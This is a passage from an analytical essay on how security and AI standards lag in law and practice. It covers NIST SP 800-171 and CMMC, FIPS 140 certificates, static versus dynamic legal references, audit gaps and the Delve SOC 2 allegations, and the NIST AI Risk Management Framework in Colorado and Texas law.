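The department prevented this with a class deviation, an order that changes a standard clause across a group of contracts. In May 2024, it told contractors to keep using Revision 2, according to Vivid Technical's *NIST 800-171 Rev 3*. DragonFli Group, a consultancy, notes that the deviation has no end date and remains in force "until rescinded".

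In October 2024 the department also put Revision 2 into a regulation, the rule for its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme, which checks contractors' security. NIST had withdrawn Revision 2 five months earlier. Smithers' *Whatever Happened to NIST SP 800-171r3* attributes the use of the withdrawn version partly to "lock-in" from the rulemaking process. The department had proposed the rule in December 2023, when Revision 2 was current, and the public had commented on that version.

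The department had good reason to want a stable target for contractors and assessors. Revision 3 cuts the number of requirements from 110 to 97, but Hive Systems' *NIST 800-171 Revision 3 Has Not Gone Anywhere* notes that the points an assessor must check rise from 320 to 422. The new version also has blanks for organizations to fill in, such as how often to review who has access to a system. Choi had criticized similar blanks in other NIST documents, but the department filled in most of these itself in an April 2025 memo, which required the access review at least every 12 months.

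Without the deviation, new contracts in mid-2024 would have required a version with those blanks still open. Companies would also have had to redo their paperwork. ComplianceForge's *NIST 800-171 Rev 2 vs Rev 3 During the CMMC Pause* warns that a company can't simply patch documents written for Revision 2 to fit Revision 3. ComplianceForge has an interest in saying so because it sells these documents, but the two versions do differ in structure.

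Revision 2 is also a much better requirement to be held to than the old disk wipe. A contractor that meets its 110 requirements has a reasonable security programme, and the old safeguards didn't become unsafe when NIST reorganized the list. The burden falls mainly on companies that want to move to Revision 3 early. They can adopt it, but they still have to show that they meet Revision 2, so they may end up keeping two sets of records.

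The argument for stability was strongest in 2024 and weakens the longer the deviation lasts. The department could have set an end date in April 2025, when it issued the values for Revision 3, because contractors then had most of what they needed to prepare.

### The suspension of July 2026

The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, revised its certification plans before it updated the version it requires. It had planned to require many contractors to pass an assessment by an outside firm, beginning on 10 November 2026. McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026) reports that the department suspended this phase on 13 July and gave a task force 60 days to recommend reforms.

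The suspension left Revision 2 of SP 800-171 in place. The Department of War announced that it would enforce the standard through self-assessments in the meantime, then changed its contract rules to match. Kiteworks' *CMMC Phase 2 Pause* describes the document that made this change as "Revision 3" of a class deviation on CMMC, which is easy to confuse with the unrelated Revision 3 of SP 800-171. The deviation requires contracting officers to remove or revise the certification requirements but keeps Revision 2 as the baseline. Officers must still check that a contractor's assessment status is current before they award or extend a contract.

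Reinhart's *CMMC and NIST Rev 3 What Defense Contractors Should Know* reports that the government had planned to publish a rule adopting Revision 3 in July 2026 but missed that date. The task force delivered its recommendations in September, and the department did not publish them. Contractors still have to follow Revision 2 more than two and a half years after NIST replaced it. A similar delay may affect SP 800-172, a companion list of safeguards against highly capable attackers. NIST has finished a new revision of that list, but the department has not yet adopted it into CMMC, according to the law firm Wiley's *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements*.

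### When a security patch puts a certificate in doubt

Certifying encryption products can tie users to an old version of the software itself. Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 140 sets requirements for cryptographic modules, the software or hardware that encrypts data and manages keys. A laboratory tests each module, then a programme run by NIST and its Canadian counterpart reviews the results and issues a certificate. US federal agencies must encrypt sensitive information with validated modules, and Revision 2 of SP 800-171 extends this requirement to defence contractors.

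The certificate covers the version that the laboratory tested. Keyfactor, which sells encryption products, advises customers in *FIPS 140-3* to check that the certificate matches the exact version they run, not just the product family.

Suppose a laboratory tests version 1.0 of a module, and someone later finds a serious flaw in it. The vendor fixes the flaw in version 1.1, but the certificate still covers only version 1.0. At that point, a customer who wants to keep running a certified module has to leave the flaw in place.

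A new validation can take a long time. According to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, software for a line of Fortinet wireless access points spent at least 348 days in NIST's process, including 183 waiting for a review to begin, though this one product's wait may not be typical. NIST has a shorter process for changes that fix publicly listed vulnerabilities, but the fixed version has no certificate until that review ends.

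Validation is still useful, because programmers make mistakes in cryptography that customers can't see, and a small change can introduce a new one. If a certificate automatically covered every later version, it would cover code the laboratory hadn't tested. The trouble starts when contract writers or auditors treat the certificate as the only evidence that matters.

The CMMC rule deals fairly well with patched modules that no longer match their certificates. It gives them as an example of a "temporary deficiency", which a contractor can record and manage under a plan without failing its assessment. The contractor can therefore install a patch before sorting out the certificate, provided that its assessor knows about this part of the rule.

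### How NIST retires old certificates

NIST also retires whole generations of certificates on dates it announces years ahead. It published FIPS 140-2 in 2001, approved its replacement, FIPS 140-3, in March 2019, and began validating modules against the new standard in September 2020. According to a timeline from Encryption Consulting, NIST stopped accepting most new submissions under the old standard a year later and the rest in April 2022.

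Existing FIPS 140-2 certificates could last until 21 September 2026, though many expired earlier because they were valid for only five years. After that date, NIST planned to move the remaining certificates to a Historical list and let agencies keep using those modules only in existing systems. AMP Inc.'s *FIPS 140-2 Expiration* makes the same point to customers who might think their equipment is about to stop working.

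For new purchases, however, NIST advises that agencies "should not include" Historical modules. Allison quotes this advice in *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux* and warns that defence contractors who rely on such modules will have weaker evidence in an audit. Allison works for a company that sells Linux software to these contractors, but the warning follows from NIST's wording.

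NIST recognized both standards for six years, and buyers, vendors and laboratories knew when that period would end. The deviation on SP 800-171 sets no end date for contractors. A drawback of the fixed date is that it applied regardless of quality, so a module with no known flaws lost its active status on the same day as one with several.

### Static and dynamic references

A legislature or agency that wants to make an outside document binding has to decide what happens when the author revises it. It can use a static reference, which covers one edition, or a dynamic reference like Ohio's, which also covers later revisions. Bremer (2022) explains that when a federal agency incorporates a document by reference, the document becomes part of the law even though the agency's rule doesn't reprint it.

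When a federal agency incorporates a document into a regulation, the Office of the Federal Register approves a particular edition, and later editions don't apply until the agency amends its rule. The department therefore couldn't have used this method to make the CMMC rule follow every new version of SP 800-171. Its contract clause could follow new versions, and did until the deviation tied it to one version.

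A static reference lets people read the law and know what it requires, but those requirements can become outdated. Bremer (2013), in *Incorporation by Reference*, discusses several ways for agencies to reduce this problem, including keeping technical standards in appendices or guidance, which are easier to change, and deciding that another standard is equivalent to the one in the rule. An equivalence decision would let the department accept Revision 3 from defence contractors who want to adopt it early, without forcing everyone else to switch from Revision 2.

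A dynamic reference lets whoever writes the outside document change people's legal duties without a vote in the legislature. In California, the state regulator of property appraisers requires them to follow a code written by the Appraisal Foundation, a small private non-profit. *Rogue Agency's 30-Year Dodge* (2020), an opinion piece in Fox and Hounds Daily, complains that the regulator enforced each new version for three decades without the public process that state rules normally go through. Appraisers could comment to the foundation, but they had no say through the state's own procedure.

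The objection is more serious when the penalties are criminal. The Lacey Act makes it a federal offence to trade in wildlife or plants taken in violation of certain foreign laws, so a foreign legislature can change what counts as a crime in the United States. *The Dynamic Incorporation of Foreign Law* (Larkin, 2015) examines whether this is compatible with the constitutional rule that both houses of Congress must pass a bill and present it to the president.

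State courts apply their own limits on how far a legislature or agency can delegate its power. *The Myth of the State Nondelegation Doctrines* (Postell and May, 2023) treats incorporation by reference as one area where these limits come up. A dynamic reference can survive such a challenge. In *Minn. Auto. Dealers Ass'n v. Minn. Pollution Control Agency*, car dealers objected that Minnesota had adopted California's vehicle emission standards "as amended", which let California change Minnesota's rules. The court upheld the rule in 2023. Emission standards are a special case, however, because federal law allows states to adopt California's standards but not to write their own.

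Ohio's cybersecurity statute avoids the worst problems of naming either a fixed version or the current one, because it gives businesses a year to adopt a new version of NIST's framework and doesn't punish those that don't. NIST can still change what a business must do to keep its defence in court, without a vote in Ohio. State laws that name NIST's AI framework involve the same choice between versions, but a one-year grace period may be too long for guidance on technology that changes every few months.

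## What security audits and certificates missed

An organization can pass an audit against the current edition of a standard and still have weak security. The standard may have gaps that leave even a fully compliant organization exposed, or the audit may fail to establish whether the organization followed the standard. Improving the standard won't fix careless auditing, and even a thorough auditor has no grounds to object to a weakness that the standard doesn't cover.

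### Gaps that remain after perfect compliance

In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) looked for gaps in three American standards by imagining an organization that did exactly what each one required and nothing else. Publication 1075, from the Internal Revenue Service, covers government agencies that receive federal tax data. PCI DSS version 3.2 is the payment card standard. CIP 007-6, from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, covers computer systems that run the power grid.

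Six researchers, with an average of 14 years' experience in security, each read P1075 line by line and logged every passage that could lead to poor security. Smaller groups then read the other two standards. The researchers discarded any issue they didn't all agree on. *How to Hack Compliance*, their companion paper on methods, explains that they did this to save time, so they may have discarded some real problems. They kept 148 issues and asked four outside experts to assess 49 of them.

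| Standard | Controls | Issues | Assessed by experts | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1075 | 309 | 81 | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| PCI DSS | 851 | 46 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| CIP 007-6 | 79 | 21 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 1,239 | 148 | 49 | 36 | 10 | 3 |

The researchers considered CIP 007-6 the strongest of the three standards and P1075 the weakest. The raw issue counts fit that ranking, but CIP 007-6 is also much shorter. CIP 007-6 and P1075 both have about one issue for every four controls, while PCI DSS has about one for every 18. These rates are only a rough comparison, because one standard may split into several controls what another covers in one.

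The researchers rated 28 of the issues as high or extremely high risk, 60 as moderate and 60 as low. One high-risk issue was in P1075's instructions for restoring a system from backups after an attack. The instructions don't require technicians to check the backups first, so a technician could follow them and restore a copy that the attacker had already infected.

P1075 also still required passwords to expire. The IRS had copied the section containing that rule from an old edition of NIST SP 800-53, which NIST had since updated twice. That section accounted for about half of P1075's issues. The researchers thought the IRS had forced agencies into a worse decision on passwords than they might have made with no standard at all.

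PCI DSS gave companies a small incentive not to use wireless scanning or automated monitoring. Assessors had to do certain extra checks only if a company used these tools, so a company that feared failing the checks could avoid them by not using the tools. The researchers rated this as low risk.

CIP 007-6 requires power companies to keep event logs for 90 days, although skilled attackers can stay in a network for years before anyone notices. The expert on the grid standard confirmed the problem and attributed it partly to fear of fines. A central log server could keep records for longer, but it would give inspectors one more device to find fault with. NERC can fine a company up to $1 million a day, and it fines companies even for problems they report themselves. The expert thought this encouraged companies to do the minimum. If he is right, tougher enforcement can make companies less willing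 to close the gaps in a standard.

### How much the experts' agreement proves

An expert confirmed an issue if they had already seen it cause security concerns or could see its effects in a live system. They called it plausible if they had seen neither but thought it could happen elsewhere. The two experts on P1075 worked for New York City Cyber Command, which protects the city government's computers, and could look for the problems in their own network.

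The results are strong for the tax and payment card standards, where the experts confirmed 35 of 40 issues, but much weaker for the grid standard. The grid expert had helped write the NERC standards, which may have made him lenient, but he pointed out that other documents in the series cover some of the gaps the researchers found by deliberately reading CIP 007-6 on its own. The researchers also chose mostly high-risk issues for the experts to assess, so the overall confirmation rate of about three-quarters doesn't necessarily apply to all 148 issues.

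All four experts had first-hand experience of auditors using the standards as line-by-line checklists. In early 2018, three auditors went through P1075 this way at New York City Cyber Command, whose compliance team had spent about four months preparing. Organizations may do more than a standard literally says, and the New York experts rejected two issues because the city already had protections that P1075 didn't require, such as encrypting entire tax records. An agency without those protections could have passed the same audit.

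A later survey suggests that most organizations do add protections. In *Above and Beyond*, Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues (2022) surveyed 40 American security professionals in sectors such as government, healthcare and finance. Thirty-seven said their organizations had added measures beyond what they thought compliance required, often after a security incident. Only 10 thought compliance was enough to establish even baseline security.

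The researchers recruited participants through personal contacts, mailing lists and social media, so the sample may not be typical. Participants also decided for themselves what went beyond their standards, and the researchers couldn't always check. Under the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, for example, authentication should be "commensurate with the risk", so no one can tell from the text whether requiring a second login factor exceeds it. Still, the survey suggests that organizations that do only what a standard requires are unusual. This helps little if a customer sees only proof of compliance, because an organization that stopped at the minimum can offer the same proof.

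### Trying to report a faulty standard

Someone who finds a flaw in a program can usually report it to the vendor and get it listed in CVE, a public catalogue of software flaws. Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues tried to report their issues in a similar way. US-CERT, the federal government's computer emergency team, replied that CVE entries were for flaws in specific software. MITRE, the non-profit that runs the catalogue, said that compliance documents were outside its responsibility and that a reasonable person could see that P1075 was never detailed enough to direct secure coding. But the auditors in New York had used P1075 to check details as fine as firewall access lists.

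The researchers contacted the IRS nine times over three months and received only automated replies. Some staff at the Department of Homeland Security wanted to help, but the department's external affairs office told them to stop communicating with the researchers.

The payment card industry was more receptive. A member of its standards council passed the findings to the group drafting version 4. The researchers learned that the group had already accepted one of their recommendations, which was to apply the standard to a company's whole network and not just the part that holds card data. The grid expert promised to raise their findings with NERC's working groups, but the next revision was years away. The author's share of revision lag can therefore begin well before the author knows about a problem, especially if nobody is responsible for receiving reports.

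### What an auditor does for a SOC 2 report

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules for SOC 2 attestation reports. The supplier's managers sign a statement that their description of its system and controls is accurate. An independent accountant then designs tests, examines the evidence and gives an opinion. For a Type II report, the accountant tests how the controls worked over a period, often several months.

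Independence rules prevent the people who run the controls from judging them. If an accountant signs test results that someone else wrote in advance, the customer gets the supplier's own claims with an accountant's name on them.

Preparing for an audit is tedious, and several companies sell software to speed it up. One of them, Delve, was founded in 2023 by two MIT dropouts and promised to use AI to make companies compliant in days. It reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

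### The allegations against Delve

In late December 2025, someone anonymously emailed hundreds of Delve's customers, claiming that the company had exposed their audit reports through a public spreadsheet and that the reports were fraudulent. Delve's chief executive confirmed to customers that a document with links to draft audit reports had been public because of human error, but denied that the reports were fraudulent.

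An employee of one of those customers then investigated with people from other customers and published the results in March 2026 under the pseudonym DeepDelver. DeepDelver (2026) alleged in *Delve* that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions and that auditors simply signed them. Of the 494 SOC 2 reports in the leaked files, 493 contained the same sentence about security software that automatically scans devices.

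WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, a page on a vendor's website, describes 493 of the 494 reports as "near-identical". DeepDelver did allege that nearly all the reports came from one template, but 493 is the number of reports that share a single sentence. A shared sentence in the description of a company's system is weak evidence of fraud on its own, because companies that use the same software to prepare for an audit may well start from the same text.

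The test results are more incriminating. DeepDelver reported identical tests and conclusions in all 259 Type II reports. Each report stated that the auditor could not test how the company handled security incidents because "there no security incidents reported", with the same missing word. Each also listed cyber insurance as a control but gave a conclusion about cyber incidents, not insurance. According to the reports, none of the companies had significantly changed the roles of key staff during the audit period, and none had lost a customer. A template can explain the repeated wording, but it is hard to believe that these claims were true of every company.

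Some drafts contained the auditor's opinion and test results before the customer had described its system. DeepDelver also compared the draft and final reports for a company called Ziina and found no difference except the audit firm's digital signature.

Other allegations concern the evidence customers gave auditors. DeepDelver described ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place, and records showing employees completing security training they had never done. Delve also gave new customers a public page listing their security measures, including some they never put in place.

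Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies all of this. It says that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports, and that reports overlap because customers adopt a fixed set of controls based on accepted standards. Delve describes the board minutes and policies as templates for customers to review and edit. According to The Tech, the founders said in a video on 3 April that the posts were a "coordinated smear campaign" based on fabricated claims and screenshots taken out of context.

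Delve's explanation is plausible for the policies and system descriptions. A template for minutes becomes false evidence only when someone submits it without holding the meeting, and responsibility then depends partly on what Delve told the customer to do. The explanation is less convincing for the test results. Delve says that customers receive a draft report to edit and that auditors test the controls afterwards. That would explain why drafts existed before the tests, but not why the drafts already contained the results.

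Delve and its accuser therefore agree that draft reports leaked and that Delve's customers used templates. They disagree about who wrote the conclusions and whether auditors did any real testing. The leaked files are strong evidence that the conclusions came from a template, but only indirect evidence of what the auditors did before signing. An auditor could have tested the controls properly and then left poor boilerplate in the report, though it would be strange for this to happen in 259 separate audits.

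DeepDelver's account is also unflattering to customers. DeepDelver's own company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because it didn't have time to rewrite them. When Delve's software used those policies to answer a buyer's security questions, the company kept quiet about the false answers. Many large buyers never looked at the SOC 2 report and just ticked a box. Others asked for proof, such as the results of a penetration test, in which security specialists try to break into a system. The company had never had one and lost several deals because of the delay. This is one company's experience, but the buyers who asked for the underlying evidence exposed the problem.

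Scape, another Delve customer, told its own clients in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its security controls existed and operated independently of Delve. That may be true. A company can be secure even if its audit is worthless, but its clients then lack the independent evidence they thought they had.

### LiteLLM and other AI companies

Many of the companies affected by the affair sell AI products. The clearest case is LiteLLM, whose software lets developers use more than 100 AI models through one interface. On 24 March 2026, days after DeepDelver's post, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM's software package, which were available for about 40 minutes. According to TechInformed, the malicious versions were designed to steal passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets from the computers of people who installed them.

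LiteLLM's website advertised SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001 certification, and TechCrunch's *Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM* (2026) reported that the company had used Delve. The attack doesn't show that LiteLLM's audit was fake, despite the jokes about Delve on social media, and a proper audit might not have prevented it. SOC 2 is supposed to cover a company's policies on software from outside suppliers, but malware can still get through, as TechCrunch pointed out.

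The attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used when building its software and that someone had tampered with five days earlier. LiteLLM told its users that it had made the damage worse by sharing one build environment between tasks, storing long-lived release credentials there, and not locking Trivy to a specific version. A careful auditor might have questioned the stored credentials, but whether the audit required this depends on which controls LiteLLM had listed. The case could therefore involve a gap in what the audit covered, a poor audit, both or neither.

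LiteLLM hired Vanta, a competitor of Delve, to help it recertify and looked for new independent auditors. It later announced a new report in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*.

Reports about other AI companies are less consistent. Inc. reported that Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x had announced moves from Delve to rival platforms. A news item reposted by Infinity Compliance quotes Lovable as saying it is not a Delve customer. Both could be right if Lovable had already left. DeepDelver attributed Lovable's SOC 2 report to Prescient Assurance, an audit firm with a better reputation than those that signed most of the leaked reports.

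### What investors, lawyers and accountants did

The start-up accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, and Delve offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests. Neither step proves the allegations, since an investor may want to avoid bad publicity and a company may want to reassure its customers.

WeMoral mentions a class action following the Delve affair but is a poor source for the details. Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* describes one suit, *Gill v. Mercor.io Corporation*, filed in a federal court in California on 1 April 2026. It accuses Mercor, which supplies data to AI developers, of failing to maintain basic security. Captain Compliance, which sells compliance services, blames Mercor's trust in Delve, but the defendant is Mercor. This fits a warning in IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) that companies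 that relied on flawed certifications may be liable themselves. In *The Delve Scandal* (2026), the law firm Jackson Lewis similarly argues that companies can't treat a SOC 2 report as a formality when they choose suppliers.

The AICPA, the accountants' professional body, has some power over the auditors. According to Lema, a vendor, the AICPA announced that it would act against its members if the auditors involved had broken professional standards, lacked licences or failed to enrol in peer review, in which accountants inspect other firms' work. The AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025) states that enrolled firms must be reviewed every three years. Lema points out that a new firm can therefore sell reports for some time before anyone reviews its work.

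The AICPA also issued guidance for these reviewers, which Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* links to the growing volume of SOC 2 work. As CertPro summarizes it, reviewers should examine several SOC 2 audits at firms that do many of them, and look at how the firms use templates and automation. This is a sensible response to the Delve allegations, because a reviewer may need to compare two reports to notice that their conclusions are boilerplate.

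The AICPA has proposed changes to the SOC 2 criteria, with comments open until mid-January, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Better criteria could close gaps in what auditors examine, but a careless auditor could still skip the tests.

### How much a certificate should reassure a buyer

The value of a certificate depends mainly on how many bad vendors fail to get one. Suppose a buyer is choosing among 1,000 software vendors, of which 800 are sound, meaning they have the controls they claim, and 200 are not. All 1,000 apply for a certificate, and 95% of the sound vendors pass.

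Suppose 800 of 1,000 vendors are sound, and auditors certify 760 of them. If the auditors are lax and also certify 80% of the unsound vendors, 160 unsound vendors get certificates, and a certified vendor has an 83% chance of being sound (760 in 920). A vendor picked at random has an 80% chance, so the certificate gives the buyer very little information. If stricter auditors certify the same 760 sound vendors but only 20% of the unsound ones, 40 unsound vendors get certificates, and the chance rises to 95%.

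| Share of unsound vendors that pass | Certified vendors that are sound | Rejected vendors that are sound |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 83% | 50% |
| 20% | 95% | 20% |

With the lax auditors, a buyer would learn more from a rejection than from a certificate. The 80 rejected vendors include 40 sound ones and 40 unsound ones, so a buyer who learns that a vendor was rejected should lower the estimated chance that it is sound from 80% to 50%. But buyers rarely find out about rejections, because vendors have no reason to advertise them.

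DeepDelver claimed that Delve told its customers none of them had ever failed an audit. If every applicant passes, a certificate leaves the buyer's estimate at 80%, unless preparing for the audit made unsound vendors sound. To judge a certificate, buyers would need to know the failure rate and how much vendors improved before the audit. The same calculation applies to any certificate, including the newer ones for managing AI. Even a strict audit can't address the gaps that Stevens and colleagues found, because a vendor can be sound in this sense and still have weaknesses the standard doesn't cover.

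### When a weak certificate attracts worse applicants

The example assumes that every vendor applies, but unsound vendors may be more likely to apply because they can't easily reassure buyers in other ways. Suppose that all 200 unsound vendors apply but only half of the 800 sound ones do. Lax auditors would then certify 380 sound and 160 unsound vendors. Only about 70% of the certified vendors would be sound, compared with 80% of all vendors, so the buyer would do better to pick at random. With the stricter auditors, the figure would still be about 90%.

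Economists call this adverse selection. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), Benjamin Edelman measured it among websites certified by TRUSTe, a company that assessed sites' privacy practices and let those it approved display a seal. He compared certified and uncertified sites using safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, which ran automated tests for problems such as spam and unwanted software. By that measure, 5.4% of TRUSTe's certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of uncertified ones.

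Certified sites still looked worse when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites. This comparison tested whether they looked worse simply because more of them were large commercial sites, which have more opportunities to misbehave. A competing seal from BBBOnline, which had somewhat stricter requirements, did not show the same problem.

The study shows that a certificate can be a bad sign when the certifier checks too little. Most TRUSTe sites were still trustworthy, though, and the study doesn't show that the seal made any site behave worse. With SOC 2, a buyer can ask for the full report and read the tests, while a visitor to a website saw only a seal. The buyers who ticked a box without opening DeepDelver's report gave up that advantage.

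## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework in law and in vendors' claims

NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023. Colorado wrote it into a statute sixteen months later, before anyone knew much about how companies would use it. By comparison, Ohio wrote NIST's Cybersecurity Framework into law more than four years after its release. Colorado has since replaced its statute, the White House has told NIST to revise the AI framework, and vendors have advertised new editions that NIST never published.

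### What the framework contains

Congress asked for the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. According to NIST's *AI RMF Development* (2021), the agency then issued a request for information in July 2021, a concept paper that December and two drafts in 2022, and held workshops during the process. NIST wrote the framework for any organization that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI.

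The first part of the framework describes what makes an AI system trustworthy, including reliability, safety, security and fairness. The second part, the Core, resembles the Core of the Cybersecurity Framework and has four functions, which NIST divides into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Under Govern, an organization sets its policies and decides who is responsible for AI risks. Under Map, it works out what a particular system is for and whom it could harm. Under Measure, it tests the system, and under Manage, it decides what to do about the risks.

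NIST's companion Playbook suggests actions for each subcategory. In July 2024, NIST added a Generative AI Profile, which adapts the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. The profile covers 12 risks, such as "confabulation" (when a system confidently presents something false), and suggests about 200 actions for managing them.

The *Executive Summary* of NIST's framework describes it as "voluntary, rights-preserving, non-sector-specific, and use-case agnostic". NIST also warns in the framework that its suggested actions "do not constitute a checklist", and repeats the point in the Playbook by inviting readers to use as many or as few suggestions as they like. The framework does not prescribe how much risk an organization should tolerate.

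NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) states that NIST will review the framework regularly, including one review with formal input from the AI community "no later than 2028". Under its numbering system, a major revision changes the first number and a minor one changes the second, so the edition after 1.0 could be 1.1 or 2.0.

### Two employers and one subcategory

The subcategory MEASURE 2.11 calls for an organization to evaluate the fairness and bias concerns it identified under Map and to document the results. Two hypothetical employers use the same program to sort job applications. Each receives 1,000 applications from men and 1,000 from women, and the program passes 300 of the men and 180 of the women on to a recruiter. The women's rate is 60% of the men's. American regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 80% as a warning sign.

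The first employer listed sex discrimination as a concern under Map, so it compares the two rates. It finds that the program lowers applicants' scores for gaps in their employment. It gets the vendor to remove that factor and tests again, and this time 270 women pass. The employer records all of this and repeats the test every quarter.

The second employer listed only age as a concern. It compares applicants over and under 40, finds similar rates and files a one-page record, but never compares men with women. Because MEASURE 2.11 refers back to whatever the organization identified under Map, this employer can also claim to have met it.

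The second employer did a poor job under Map, but NIST sets no minimum there either. The Playbook helps a little by suggesting that organizations compare results between groups and decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable, though each organization sets its own limit. Even an employer that discovered the 60% figure could leave the program unchanged, because NIST includes accepting a risk among the possible responses under Manage. Choi objected to the same freedom in the Cybersecurity Framework.

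A job applicant or a regulator would learn little from either employer's claim to follow the framework. The test records would be much more useful, especially if they showed which groups the employer compared and what it changed afterwards.

### Colorado's statute

Colorado's 2024 act would have required companies to run a risk-management programme if they used AI systems that play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Whether a programme was reasonable would have depended on the guidance in "the latest version" of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, in the management-system standard ISO/IEC 42001 or in a comparable framework, as well as on the company's size and the sensitivity of its data.

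The act also gave companies an affirmative defence in actions brought by the state's attorney general. To use it, a company had to discover the violation through feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review, cure it, and otherwise comply with a recognized framework. The act again named the latest version of NIST's as one such framework.

This defence was narrower than the phrase "safe harbour" suggests. The second employer in the example couldn't have used it with only a one-page record about age, because it had neither found nor fixed the difference between men and women. It might have done better under the risk-management duty, since a regulator would have had to argue about what was reasonable.

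Colorado also omitted the one-year grace period that Ohio gives businesses to adopt a new edition. A company that complied with version 1.0 could have been out of date as soon as NIST published a revision.

None of this took effect. The legislature postponed the act from February to June 2026, then replaced it with a law signed on 14 May 2026 that removed both the risk-management duty and the defence. No judge therefore had to decide what it means to comply with a framework that sets no minimum, and there is no evidence from Colorado on whether the legal benefit would have improved companies' behaviour. Some companies had presumably started to prepare, and they may still find that work useful, but it won't give them this defence in Colorado.

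### Texas and the federal government

Texas still has a law that refers to NIST's AI guidance, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026. The act bans certain intentional misuses of AI, such as developing it to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. It protects a company that discovers a violation through an internal review if the company substantially complies with the "most recent version" of NIST's Generative AI Profile or with another recognized framework.

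A company in Texas may not need NIST's document to get this protection, which also covers companies that discover a violation through testing or through feedback from someone who believes one has occurred. NIST's guidance matters mainly to companies that find the problem in their own internal review.

The profile is also an odd choice because it is about generative AI, while the Texas law covers AI in general. If a bank uses a model that scores loan applications but generates no text or images, many of the profile's suggestions, such as those on confabulation, would be irrelevant. The bank could instead rely on NIST's main framework as "another" recognized framework. For a company that does use generative AI, it is hard to say what "substantially complies" means, because the profile contains about 200 suggestions and NIST expects each reader to choose among them.

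Federal agencies were more closely tied to the framework under President Biden. His Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 called for minimum practices for government uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety, some of them drawn from NIST's framework. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memoranda on using and buying AI. They set out minimum practices for high-impact uses, including testing before deployment and human oversight, but they don't make compliance with NIST's framework a general condition of selling AI to the government.

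An agency can still write the framework into a particular contract, and NIST wants agencies to use it. In slides for a 2026 standards summit, Schlenoff mentions plans for more guidance to support agencies. A supplier should therefore check its own contract. It can't infer a duty from the 2023 order, and the order's repeal doesn't cancel a promise the supplier made separately.

### The revision that the White House ordered

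In America's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to revise the framework "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". NIST had planned to formally review the framework no later than 2028.

NIST will presumably delete or rewrite the category under Govern that calls for organizations to prioritize workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. The effect on other items is harder to predict. MEASURE 2.11 uses the words "fairness and bias", and MEASURE 2.12 covers environmental impact without mentioning climate change. NIST could keep both under a literal reading of the instruction or cut them under a broad one.

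In March 2026, NIST (2026) listed a revised framework among its future work in a slide presentation to an advisory committee. By June, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page stated, "The AI RMF 1.0 is being revised." In August, NIST displayed a notice that a revised version was in progress, but the notice gave no date or plan for public comment. NIST had not published the revision by early December 2026, more than sixteen months after the Action Plan.

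In the meantime, NIST has changed the web page that introduces the framework. In January 2025, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) page still said that Biden's order had helped prompt the Generative AI Profile, and it mentioned a State Department profile on AI and human rights. NIST had removed both references by June 2026. It has also continued to build on version 1.0, releasing a concept note in April 2026 for a profile that would guide operators of critical infrastructure, such as energy and water systems, towards particular practices. That profile may also need changes once the revised framework appears.

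### What happens to laws that follow the latest version

A dynamic reference makes sense if new editions are usually better than old ones. NIST's reversal on password expiry, for example, was an improvement because research supported it. The Action Plan, by contrast, gave NIST a list of subjects to remove. A company that kept its diversity process would be following superseded advice, even though nobody had shown that the process made AI systems riskier.

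Colorado's legislature wanted to prevent discrimination by AI systems, and its act used the NIST framework as a benchmark. The federal government later ordered NIST to edit the framework on a closely related subject, and Colorado had no say in the edits. If NIST had finished the revision while the act was in force, the new text would have become part of the benchmark immediately.

The practical damage might have been modest. Anyone could still test for bias if NIST deleted a reference to diversity, and the act imposed its own duty to take reasonable care against discrimination. The first employer in the example would carry on as before, but the second does only what is on a list, so a shorter list would let it do less.

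The democratic counterargument is that voters elect presidents partly to change what federal agencies do, and a state that borrows a federal document accepts the risk that it will change. Colorado's act at least let companies follow another recognized framework instead, and the attorney general could designate one.

A static reference to version 1.0 would have protected Colorado from the edits, but it would also have left out the Generative AI Profile. NIST wrote most of version 1.0 before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and had to add the profile eighteen months after the framework. Ohio's one-year delay would be a reasonable compromise, because it would give a legislature time to read a new edition and reject it if necessary.

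The Action Plan mentions the framework, but the Texas law names the Generative AI Profile. The profile's 12 risks include harmful bias, environmental impacts, and information integrity, which covers misinformation. If NIST also removes these three from the profile, a company in Texas could substantially comply with the most recent version without considering them. If NIST revises only the framework, the revision may have little effect on the Texas law.

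### "Super intelligence" and the framework's name

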